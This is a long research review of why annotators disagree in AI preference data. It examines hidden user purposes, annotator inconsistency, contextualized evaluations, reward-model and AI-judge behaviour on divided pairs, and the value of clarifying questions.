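Saravanan and colleagues say that persistent disagreement may reflect lasting values, but also stable differences in how people judge, including "hidden task interpretations". They don't treat purpose as a separate cause, so what follows about purpose is an inference from their model, not one of their results.

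In a hypothetical example, 100 annotators see the short and long mortgage answers. Seventy choose whichever suits the purpose they have in mind, twenty always choose the short answer because they dislike long ones, and ten pick at random. Nobody has told them the user's purpose, so each imagines the meeting or the house purchase with equal probability. Each may imagine a purpose afresh at every sitting or always imagine the same one.

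| Measurement | New purpose each sitting | Same purpose every time |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for short and long answers | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| Different people disagree | 48% | 48% |
| Same person disagrees on repeat | 40% | 5% |
| Persistent disagreement, *τ* | 0.16 | 0.86 |

Seventy of the annotators respond to purpose in the same way in both columns, but none of the three quantities measures purpose. A researcher who used the gap formula would conclude from the first column that most of the disagreement was noise, and from the second that most of it came from fixed differences between people. In the second case, she might start building profiles of their tastes. If annotators noticed the problem and could abstain, the same effect would appear as missing preference instead.

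Three-way choices could reveal changing purposes that repeated questions miss. An annotator who imagines a new purpose each time still has a definite favourite on each occasion, so few people would choose the medium answer. If preferences looked sharply opposed within each sitting but unstable between sittings, changing purposes would be a natural explanation and fixed tastes a poor one, though changes of mood could produce the same pattern.

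### A within-person test

The direct way to separate purpose from taste is to have the same person judge the same pair of responses under two stated purposes, twice under each. The repeats show how often her choice changes when the purpose stays the same. This design is also an inference from the model. It needs the same precautions as ordinary repeats, including delays between sessions and a random order of purposes and responses.

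Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be a person's average choices under the first and second purposes. Write *D*<sub>switch</sub> for how often she disagrees with herself when the purpose changes, and now let *D*<sub>same</sub> be how often she does so when it stays the same, averaged over the two purposes. By the same reasoning as before,

$$D_{\text{switch}} - D_{\text{same}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathrm{E}\big[(m_1-m_2)^2\big]$$

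where E means the average over people. The right-hand side is zero if purpose makes no difference to anyone and 1 if everyone completely reverses her choice.

The 100 annotators would disagree with themselves 5% of the time when the purpose stayed the same and 75% of the time when it changed. The 70-point gap is the share of annotators whose choice depends on the purpose. The gap would be the same whether they had usually imagined one purpose or several, because the researcher now supplies the purpose.

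The test also measures lasting differences between annotators who are given the same purpose. Different annotators would disagree 9.5% of the time when told about the meeting and 37.5% when told about the house purchase, or 23.5% on average. The rate is much higher for the house purchase because the twenty people who dislike long answers then differ from the rest. Applying the gap formula to the average gives a persistent disagreement of 2 × (0.235 − 0.05) = 0.37 within purposes.

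A researcher would have to guard against annotators who change their choice mainly because they think the experiment calls for it. Including extra text that states no purpose, and pairs on which both purposes favour the same response, would help to detect this. The design also suits annotators better than users, because a user with a meeting in two minutes who pretends to be buying a house has to guess at another person's needs, as an annotator does.

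Even a perfect result wouldn't be enough to determine how much of the disagreement in an existing dataset comes from purpose, because that depends on which purposes its annotators imagined. In the example, stating the purpose cuts disagreement between people from 48% to 23.5%, so differences in purpose account for about half of it. If 90% of the annotators had imagined the meeting, disagreement would have been about 21% before the purpose was stated, and stating it would have removed only 9 points.

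## Studies of datasets in which several people judge the same responses

To find out why annotators disagree, researchers need datasets that keep each person's judgment when several people compare the same pair of responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few public datasets do, and that no two people in PRISM rated the same response. MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a forerunner of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, are two exceptions. Four people judged each pair in MultiPref, and three to five did in HelpSteer2. For *Diverging Preferences*, researchers obtained the individual judgments from both datasets and looked for the causes of disagreement.

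### What annotators disagreed about

Two of MultiPref's four annotators were ordinary crowdworkers and two were experts, whom *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as having a graduate degree in a relevant field. All four said which response they preferred and whether it was much or only slightly better. HelpSteer2's crowdworkers scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, so the researchers treated the response with the higher score as preferred and a gap of two or more points as a strong preference.

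The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least two annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. The HelpSteer2 figures include pairs that the original release left out because annotators disagreed so much.

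The researchers read 100 pairs that had divided the judges in each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset.

| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which of several valid readings of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
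| Format | Lists, headings and organisation | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Mostly the quality of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a request is safe to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | One response that complies and one that refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
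| Errors | False statements and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160%, so the average divided pair had about 1.6 causes. The frequencies are rough. Nearly all are even numbers, which suggests that they come from the samples of 50. If so, 20% means ten pairs, and the true figure could easily be from 11% to 33%. The frequencies also depend on the prompts. Disagreement over two refusals appears only in MultiPref, probably because that dataset includes prompts written to test whether models are harmless.

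Underspecified tasks are the most obvious place to look for hidden purposes. One HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduced itself as a server and described its strengths, while the other displayed a command line and waited for input. Someone who wanted to practise database commands would need the second.

However, the researchers used this label only when the two responses addressed different readings of the task. The short and long mortgage answers address the same reading, so a disagreement over them would count as verbosity. In a similar, real example from MultiPref, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, and the annotators disagreed over whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word one was better. Some may have imagined a shopper at the counter and others someone planning weeks ahead, or some may just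 dislike long answers.

*Diverging Preferences* treats verbosity as a matter of style and attributes such disagreements mainly to individual taste. It has no direct evidence for taste over purpose, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the annotators. MultiPref's annotators rated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately but did not record what they thought the response was for. The researchers do mention purpose when they define complexity, describing these responses as suited to users with different "backgrounds and goals", but that category covers only a tenth of the divided pairs.

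The researchers concluded that most disagreement reflects real differences between people rather than noise. Their method probably underestimates how much of it is noise. Two responses almost always differ in length or format, so a reader looking for a reason for a disagreement will usually find one, even if one of the two people clicked at random. The three readers also agreed only moderately about which causes applied to a pair (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

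The taxonomy also can't test the prediction that disagreement is more common on underspecified prompts, because the researchers labelled only the divided pairs. If a fifth of the pairs on which everyone agreed also had underspecified prompts, disagreement would be no more likely on those prompts than on others.

### How reward models and AI judges treat divided pairs

In theory, a Bradley–Terry model gives two responses equal scores when the vote splits evenly. In the experiments for *Diverging Preferences*, reward models usually gave one response a clearly higher score even when annotators were divided. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, put the responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when they agreed on a tie. The gap was 1.22 on divided pairs and 1.34 on the most strongly divided pairs.

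The researchers also tested whether a small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses could identify the pairs that strongly divided people. Given one such pair and one other pair, random guessing would pick the divisive one half the time. Reward models that output a single score per response were right between 40% and 49% of the time. Training on every individual judgment, instead of one combined label per pair, didn't help.

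The likely reason is that the reward model relies on similar prompts. If longer answers usually won in training, it will score the 356-word answer about necklaces clearly higher than the other answer, however people voted on that pair. So in practice, opposite preferences may rarely cancel out as neatly as in the earlier mortgage example. The model may instead favor answers that suit whichever purpose was more common among similar prompts.

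AI judges, language models that developers use to compare responses, behaved similarly. In MultiPref, one judge named a winner on 73.8% of divided pairs and 73.1% of pairs where people agreed on the winner, but on only 42.6% of pairs that people considered tied. The pattern was weaker in HelpSteer2, where the judge named a winner on 57.3% of divided pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones.

When a model can't tell why someone is asking about mortgages, it can ask, but the researchers found that an AI judge tended to mark down clarifying questions. On underspecified prompts, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several possible answers and 6.94 to responses that asked for clarification. The researchers then examined the 50 prompts that seemed most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. On six underspecified prompts, one response asked for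 clarification, and that response lost in five of the six comparisons. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, and users may well prefer getting an answer to being asked a question. Still, a developer who used such a judge to choose between models would probably end up with one that asks for clarification less often.

### Judgments that may not reflect a preference

The ten causes rest on the assumption that annotators preferred the responses they chose. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many judgments don't reflect a stable preference. Some are what survey researchers call non-attitudes, which are answers people give without having an opinion, because they want to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. When later surveys offered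 "I don't know" as an answer, the results changed dramatically.

In other cases people construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Psychologists have found that someone may choose A over B and then give B the higher rating, or react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate. An annotator who imagines a new purpose in each session would be another example. Ghafouri and colleagues consider such preferences weak evidence because they don't carry over well to new contexts. Knowing the purpose might make some of these preferences predictable.

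People may also understand the question differently. For example, they may take "helpful" to mean informative, supportive or actionable. This comes closest to a hidden difference in purpose. Asking the same annotator again can't reveal it, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean actionable will answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for such differences through interviews or statistical comparisons of how different groups answer, and then improving the instructions.

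If disagreement comes from differences in purpose, better instructions would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a company tells all its annotators that "helpful" means actionable. They will agree more often about mortgage answers, but because their judgments represent fewer of the company's users, who will still include people with a meeting in two minutes as well as house buyers.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases, the sample doesn't show how often people are inconsistent. PRISM's participants also rated the first responses in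 a conversation side by side, so a greeting might have scored 10 because the response next to it was better.

The team's most striking result comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When two prompts had the same meaning, a person's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Leaving out the least consistent annotators therefore raised the ratings, which flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

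Unlike everyday preference data, these ratings are about harm, and the annotators rated prompts instead of choosing between responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They also say that nobody has yet shown that filtering annotators this way produces a better reward model. Filtering could make the model worse if some of the inconsistency comes from annotators imagining different purposes for different prompts. Someone who imagines a trainee engineer behind one reactor prompt and a saboteur behind the other will look unreliable, while someone who always imagines a saboteur will look consistent.

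Carelessness is a simpler explanation for these findings, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers report that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, and that it varied with the content and wording of the prompt. However, people can pass an attention check and still skim dull responses, such as a pair of greetings.

### How often people repeat their choices

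A better measure of stability comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on stored facts about them. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, one with access to some of the participant's personal information and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

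They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their first preference in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when it had been strong and in 17 of 29 (59%) when it had been slight, but with samples this small, the difference could be due to chance. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true overall rate could be from about 57% to 78%, and the range is wider because only ten people made the judgments. Some of the 24 changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

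A repeat rate of 68% can arise in different ways, so it doesn't show that a third of choices are random. If a person picks one response 80% of the time, she will make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But the rate would also be 68% if people had completely fixed preferences on 36% of pairs and tossed a coin on the other 64%. Two rounds of judgments can't distinguish these possibilities.

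These participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they had less need than an annotator to invent a purpose, but they still often changed their minds. This suggests that some disagreement would remain in preference data even if every annotator knew exactly what the response was for. However, the participants may no longer have had their original purpose when they judged the answers again. Someone who asked about mortgages before a meeting last month, for example, would now have to imagine that meeting, much as an annotator would.

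The 68% is also surprisingly close to the 65% that Pitis and colleagues gave as the typical rate of agreement between different annotators. Putting both into the gap formula gives a persistent disagreement of 2 × (0.35 − 0.32) = 0.06, which would mean that lasting differences between people hardly matter. This result isn't reliable, because the two figures come from different people doing different tasks, and a repeat rate of 78% would raise it to 0.26. Researchers need both figures from the same dataset.

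Other kinds of annotation also produce unstable answers. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. But in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people who rated how similar two responses were gave very stable ratings when they repeated the task, even though they often disagreed with one another. Part of the difficulty with preferences may therefore be in deciding what one wants from a response.

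### Hesitation and more than one acceptable answer

If two annotators had clear but conflicting purposes, each should find the choice easy. *Tracing How Annotators Think* offers some evidence on whether they do. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of responses. The text was blurred except where they moved the mouse, so the researchers could record what they read and for how long. Annotators who disagreed read about 7% more slowly than those who agreed, and switched between the two responses more often.

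The researchers interpret this as indecision, which suggests that some disagreements come from weak preferences. But the effects are small, and an annotator may hesitate because she can think of two purposes that call for different answers. She might then look at the prompt again for clues. Annotators looked again at the prompt in 26% of cases and at the response they chose in 38%. Most of the prompts were probably short enough to remember, so this is weak evidence that annotators weren't thinking about the user's purpose.

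Annotators also gave a reason for each choice, from a list that included "more helpful", "more accurate" and "more concise". Sharing a reason was not significantly associated with agreement, although the result came close (*p* = 0.055). The labels are probably too broad, since a person with a meeting and a house buyer could both give "more helpful" as the reason for opposite choices.

A forced choice can also create disagreement between people who would be content with either response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each response separately. The prompts concerned sensitive matters such as religion and language, and three participants judged three responses to each prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. A system that kept only the most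 popular response to these prompts would have discarded others that most participants accepted.

The 79% mostly reflects how willing participants were to accept responses. They accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted each response independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they had something in mind. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted a response with practical advice, and two of them also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

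These results are relevant to estimating how much harm a hidden purpose does. If a house buyer chooses a long answer about mortgages over a short one, her choice doesn't show how much worse the short one would be for her. Asking her whether each answer is acceptable would give some idea.

### Annotators compared with the people who wrote the prompts

Cai and Li argue that users judge answers to their own questions best, but they don't compare users' judgments with annotators'. The best direct comparison comes from web search. For *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) asked paid assessors to contribute searches from their own Google histories, and collected 23,530. In each experiment, the person who had made a search and up to five others saw two sets of ten results side by side. Each chose the set they would prefer if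 they had made the search. The researchers didn't tell participants which searches were their own, although participants could recognise them.

In five of the six experiments, the researchers deliberately made one set worse, for example by replacing good results with ones from much further down Google's list. They scored a choice of the better set as 1, no preference as 0 and a choice of the worse set as −1. The owners of the searches had higher average scores in all five experiments, but the advantage was at most 0.049 and statistically significant in only three.

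Even a small advantage for search owners can greatly reduce the number of assessors needed. One experiment used long searches and produced the worse set of results by removing each search's third word, so "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" lost "Mastercard". Researchers would need 24 owners to detect the difference reliably, compared with 43 other assessors. In another experiment, where the worse set had two weaker results inserted near the top, using owners did not reduce the number needed.

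The sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Ordinary assessors disliked it, while owners were fairly neutral, and data from live users also showed a fairly neutral response. The researchers couldn't reveal what the change was, but in a case like this, ordinary assessors' judgments would mislead a developer about what users want.

Owners may have done better because they knew more about the subject rather than because they knew why they had searched. The study also counts a choice as correct if it matches the set that is better on average, so an owner who wanted something unusual and chose accordingly would count as wrong. The 0.049 advantage may therefore understate how much owners know about their own needs. Chouldechova and Mease expected the advantage to grow as search results became more personal.

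Paid annotators' preferences also differ with expertise. *Whose Gold?* reports that in MultiPref, the majority of experts and the majority of crowdworkers favoured opposite responses on 29.8% of items, yet the ranking of the six models stayed the same. Expertise can't explain all of this disagreement, because any two small groups of annotators would differ on some pairs. But developers who check only whether their annotators produce a sensible leaderboard could miss such disagreement, since two groups can agree about which model is best overall and still want different answers to many individual questions.

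In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people judging on a user's behalf agreed with each other 94.4% of the time on the original prompts but only 40.0% of the time on prompts personalised for that user. The second figure comes from a very small sample, with a margin of error of 43 points. The personalised prompts also tended to have longer responses and more requirements to track. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that more context about a user always brings agreement.

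AI judges had similar trouble in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. A judge with access to participants' stored information predicted their clear preferences 58.1% of the time, hardly better than the 55.0% from always picking the answer written without that information. The judge chose the more personal answer in 67% of comparisons, averaged over both orders of presentation, while participants chose it in 45%. Knowing facts about a person is evidently a poor substitute for knowing what she wants from a particular request. The study gives the example of someone who once asked for explanations suited to her profession and now wants a general overview.

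### How much disagreement purpose could explain

The ten causes in *Diverging Preferences* allow only a very wide estimate of how much disagreement comes from differences in purpose. Underspecified tasks account for about a fifth of the response pairs that annotators disagree on, or roughly 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2. Some of these disagreements may not involve purpose, since two people with the same purpose can still read a prompt differently.

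Hidden purposes could also lie behind disagreements over verbosity and complexity. Because the causes overlap, the share of divided pairs with at least one of these three causes can only be given as a range, which is 38% to 68% for MultiPref and 44% to 76% for HelpSteer2. Purpose might explain these pairs, but taste or chance might explain many of them too. Adding format would raise the upper limits to 88% and 100%, which would rule out almost nothing. The lower limit for purpose is close to zero, because the labels don't establish that annotators had different purposes on any pair.

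The most reasonable single figure to quote is that a fifth of divided pairs had underspecified tasks, as long as readers don't treat it as a measurement of purpose. It would leave out every pair like the two mortgage answers and include some pairs that have nothing to do with purpose. There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

Repeated judgments of the pairs in MultiPref would narrow the range by showing how much of the disagreement is unstable. Researchers could also ask annotators for one line on what they thought the user wanted the response for. If people who disagreed about the necklace answers usually described different shoppers, a difference in purpose would become a much more plausible cause. But an annotator who likes long answers might choose the long one first and then describe a shopper who needed it. To rule that out, researchers have to assign the purpose before anyone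 chooses.

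## Experiments that state the purpose to human judges and to models

If hidden purposes cause much of the disagreement in preference data, telling every judge the same purpose should make them agree more often. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing this directly. The study took 3,580 prompts from five collections used to compare language models, and used three models to classify which prompts needed more context. All three flagged the same 1,881 prompts (53%). This is only a rough count of underspecified prompts, because the models classified prompts by whether context would help, not by whether it would change which response was better.

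A language model then wrote an average of about nine follow-up questions for each prompt, and another model chose one answer to each question. Together, the answers described an imaginary user. For one prompt about how antibiotics work, the questions covered the user's background in biology, her reason for asking and how much detail she wanted.

People compared responses from three pairs of models under three conditions: no context, context for the judges only, and context for both the judges and the models that wrote the responses. Three people judged each of 100 prompts for every pair of models and every condition, which makes 2,700 ratings, and they could call a tie. Five AI judges did the same task. Agreement was the share of ratings that matched the most common rating for that prompt.

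| Judges | Who had the context | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Nobody | 70.7% | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| People | Judges | 75.0% | 71.3% | 74.0% |
| People | Judges and models | 76.0% | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| AI | Nobody | 68.0% | 64.0% | 73.2% |
| AI | Judges | 78.3% | 74.6% | 81.0% |
| AI | Judges and models | 74.5% | 74.9% | 75.9% |

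Human agreement rose by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points when the judges had the context. The smallest rise means that 8 more ratings out of 300 matched the most common one, and the largest means that 26 more did. Only the largest rise was statistically significant. In that case the models had the context too, so the judges with context and the judges without it compared different responses.

These percentages make agreement look stronger than it is, because judges choosing at random would also score high on this measure. With two equally likely options, three random judges are unanimous a quarter of the time, which scores 100%, and otherwise split two to one, which scores 67%, so the average is 75%. With three equally likely options, all three judges sometimes differ, which scores 33%, and the average falls to about 63%.

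The human agreement figures seem to count a tie as a third option. The paper describes them as excluding ties, but one is 65.99%, and three judges with only two options can't score below 67%. If random judges called a tie a tenth of the time, they would score about 69%, so people without the context agreed hardly more than random judges. One likely reason is that the models in each pair had similar rankings on a public leaderboard, so many of the responses may have been about equally good. The context helped, but not by much, since the best human result was 76% and a two-to-one split on every prompt would score 67%.

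### What the context contained

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of purpose, because only some of the follow-up questions were about purpose, such as whether the user was learning a programming tool for work or as a hobby. Others were about the user's expertise, age, location or budget, and some were about how long the response should be or whether it should be a list of steps. A judge who knows that a user wants a one-line answer about mortgages doesn't also need to know why, for example that she has a meeting. Judges who knew only the purpose would probably have agreed less than these judges did.

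The judges' task changed too. Judges given context had to mark whether each response satisfied each of the imaginary user's answers before choosing a winner. Working through the same checklist can increase agreement whatever the list contains, and no comparison group worked through a list of irrelevant details. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) shows that other kinds of information can also increase agreement. It tested AI judges on whether responses leaked private information or left out something they should have included. Every pair of judges agreed more after seeing how people had labelled other responses to the same task, even though these labels did not state a user's purpose.

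In the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues, agreement among the AI judges rose by 2.7 to 10.9 points, and all of the rises were significant. But the judges were told to check each answer in the context and choose the response that incorporated more of those answers, and judges who apply the same rule should agree more often. Their scores also aren't directly comparable with people's, because five judges choosing at random would score about 69% with two options and 56% with three.

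The paper also reports agreement of 77% to 83% on prompts where one response satisfied more of the user's answers than the other. It attributes these figures to human judges, but the figures it gives for agreement without context (68.03%, 64.00% and 73.22%) are exactly those of the AI judges. The higher figures may therefore also be from AI judges, which makes them poor evidence about people.

### Why some rankings flipped

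Malaviya and colleagues found that context could change which model human judges preferred. Without context, judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, and the rest were ties. When the judges and models both had the context, judges preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. The order of Gemma and Jamba also flipped.

However, none of the human rankings flipped when only the judges had the context. Gemini still beat GPT-4o, by 51% to 41%. The human rankings flipped only with new responses, so the flips may mainly show that some models were better at following detailed requests. The AI judges reversed all three rankings when only they had the context, though one of these had been almost a tie. A developer who relied on AI judges would have concluded that context changes preferences much more than the human ratings suggest.

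Context also changed the explanations judges gave. The share based on surface qualities, such as style, tone and length, fell by 5 to 7 points, and more explanations mentioned relevance or completeness. This fits the idea that people fall back on general impressions when they don't know what a response is for. Another possible explanation is that a checklist of requirements gives judges more to write about.

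The experiment leaves two of the four predictions about purpose untested. It includes only prompts that the models classified as needing context, so it can't show whether judges disagree more on those prompts than on others. The results also don't include how often the same person reversed their choice when the context changed.

### Wrong guesses and wrong judgments

A reward model that isn't given the user's purpose can infer the wrong one, or infer the right one and still rank the responses incorrectly for it. Pitis and colleagues prove a bound that separates these two errors.

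Take two responses to one prompt. Let *g*(*c*) be how much better the first response really is in context *c*, and let *ĝ*(*c*) be the model's estimate of that gap. If the true context is *c* and the model guesses *ĉ*, then

$$|g(c)-\hat g(\hat c)| \;\le\; |g(c)-\hat g(c)| \;+\; |\hat g(c)-\hat g(\hat c)|$$

The left-hand side is the total error. The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if it knew the context, and the second is the difference made by guessing the wrong context.

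In the earlier table of utilities, the long mortgage answer is 10 points better than the short one for a buyer and 3 points worse for someone with a meeting. Suppose a buyer asks the question. If told her purpose, a model would estimate the gap at 8 points. Without being told, it wrongly infers that she has a meeting and estimates −3. The error in judging the answers is 2 points, and the wrong inference about her purpose adds 11. The bound is exact here because these sum to the total error, 10 − (−3) = 13.

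For a prompt that people send in several contexts, Pitis and colleagues define a response's utility as its average over those contexts. Let *p*(*z*) be the true share of users in context *z*, and put a hat on the model's estimate of it. The bound becomes

$$\Big|\sum_z p(z)\,g(z)-\sum_z \hat p(z)\,\hat g(z)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z)\,|g(z)-\hat g(z)| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat g(z)|\,|p(z)-\hat p(z)|$$

A mistake about the mix of purposes matters most where the gap between the responses is large. If 60% of users have a meeting and 40% are buying a house, the long answer is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 points on average. A model that scores both cases perfectly but puts the share of users with a meeting at 80% would estimate 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4 and wrongly favour the short answer.

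Pitis and colleagues conclude that it may be worth paying annotators to specify contexts as well as rank responses. If models judge well once they know the context, the remaining problem is mostly identifying it. The bound doesn't show that models can judge well when given the context, so the researchers built a dataset to test this.

### A dataset in which every choice reverses

The reversal dataset contains 11,167 prompts, 1,000 of them reserved for testing. Each prompt comes with two responses and two contexts. The response that is better in one context is worse in the other, as with the two openings for the essay on pineapple pizza, so a model that sees no context can't average more than 50% accuracy.

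The contexts come in two forms. A criterion states which quality to reward, such as verified facts about nutrition. A scenario describes who is asking and why, without mentioning the criterion. The scenario is much closer to a purpose, because the model has to infer what the person needs.

| Judge | No context | With criterion | With scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 52% | 93% | 81% |
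| Mistral 7B reward model | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| The same reward model after further training | 51% | 98.5% | 96% |
| The researchers, on 100 cases of each kind | not tested | 97% | 95% |

GPT-4 Turbo did 15 points worse with scenarios than with criteria, so it seems to have had trouble working out what a purpose requires. The people who checked the dataset did almost equally well with both forms, which suggests that the scenarios contained enough information. GPT-4 Turbo's scores may understate its ability, because it rated each response separately on a ten-point scale and the researchers broke ties at random.

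Further training nearly closed the gap, but the training examples came from the same process as the test examples. Multifaceted Bench is a fairer test because other researchers wrote its contexts. The further training raised accuracy on it from 68% to 79%, so part of the skill carried over to new material.

Because GPT-4 Turbo wrote these cases to make the preference flip, they can't show how often real choices reverse. It also discarded cases where it judged that the flip had failed, and about 27% of the original 42,000 prompts remained. As an estimate of how many prompts have conflicting purposes, that share could be too low, because some prompts may have failed only because GPT-4 Turbo wrote a poor example, or too high, because two ordinary responses to the same prompt might not have differed in the way that mattered.

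### Judges that ignore the context

Pitis and colleagues also gave models contexts that should have overridden their usual preferences. One context asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor responses higher. A model that followed this instruction would rarely choose the response the original judges preferred. On real choices by users of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, GPT-4 Turbo still chose the preferred response 39% of the time, and the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct chose it 70% of the time. Even the reward model with further training chose it 52% of the time.

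These models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. More recent work suggests that the problem persists in at least one area, safety. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), which is about AI judges with rigid prior assumptions about what is safe, cites a 2025 finding that common safety judges missed a large share of unsafe responses when safety depended on the user's profile. It also cites evidence that some judges can adapt to a simple change from a strict to a lenient definition of safety. A developer who adds the user's purpose to a judge's instructions should therefore test whether the judgments change when the purpose does.

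### Guessing the context behind real choices

Real users' choices are a harder test because nobody recorded the context. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4 write a likely criterion for each. GPT-4 read the prompt and both responses, picked its own favourite, and then wrote the criterion without seeing the user's choice. Adding these criteria improved the models' predictions of users' choices by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points. The strongest reward models gained least, rising from about 77–78% to 78–79%.

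Even these small gains may not come from information about the user's purpose. The criterion reflects GPT-4's comparison of the two responses, so it could help a weaker model by giving it a stronger model's judgment. GPT-4 Turbo also improved, by five points, but this may be because the criterion came from a side-by-side comparison, whereas GPT-4 Turbo normally rated each response alone.

When GPT-4 could also see the user's choice, the criterion it wrote raised the accuracy of the reward model with further training from 77% to 91%. This gain may not support the prediction that models given the purpose predict choices better, because a criterion written to explain a choice can reveal the choice. GPT-4 could write a plausible criterion even for a user who had clicked at random. Using a criterion inferred from a choice to predict that choice is circular, and critics found the same problem in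 early media research.

Guessing the purpose without seeing the choice gave only a small gain, but purpose may still matter, because the prompt may not reveal it. In that case, the information has to come from the user.

### What a clarifying question is worth

An assistant can ask the user what she wants the response for, but she then has to spend time answering. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a standard idea from decision theory to weigh the benefit against this cost. The value of a question *q* is the utility the assistant expects to achieve after hearing the answer, minus the utility it expects from acting immediately:

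$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\max_a \mathrm{EU}(a\mid y)\;-\;\max_a \mathrm{EU}(a)$$

Here *y* is a possible answer from the user, *a* is a response the assistant could give, and EU is expected utility. The assistant should ask only if this value is greater than the utility lost by asking.

For the mortgage question, the best single response is the long one, with an average utility of 4.0. Learning each user's purpose could let the assistant raise the average to 5.8, so asking is worth up to 1.8 points. If one user in ten gave the wrong impression of her purpose, the average would be 5.2 and asking would be worth only about 1.2 points.

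Only people with a meeting benefit from being asked. They get a useful answer instead of a useless one, but they have the least time to reply. Buyers would have received the long answer anyway, so the question only delays them. If preference training has instead taught the assistant to give everyone the short answer, asking is worth 5.8 − 1.8 = 4.0 points, and only buyers benefit. So a developer who doesn't know which default is best may badly misjudge the value of asking.

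Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand for each task. One reason is that the rule accounts for the stakes. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so diagnosis justified more questions.

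### Trials with people

Experiments with real users show that clarifying questions can help, though most of these experiments also changed other things. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health concerns with two assistants in random order, an ordinary Gemini model and a version trained to seek context. The context-seeking version asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first responses, and the ordinary model did so in 8%.

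Participants preferred it for helpfulness, understanding their goals and tailoring its answers to their situation. They had no clear preference about ease of use, efficiency or which assistant they would choose next time. Its screen layout was also different and kept its questions separate from the answer. This may have mattered, because in an earlier round of interviews, where questions sometimes appeared in the middle of long answers, only one person in ten answered them directly.

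The benefit may also depend on purpose. People trying to find the cause of a symptom had longer conversations with the context-seeking assistant, averaging 5.0 turns instead of 3.3, but people with other health questions did not. In the interviews, those who preferred the ordinary assistant generally felt less need to narrow down their question.

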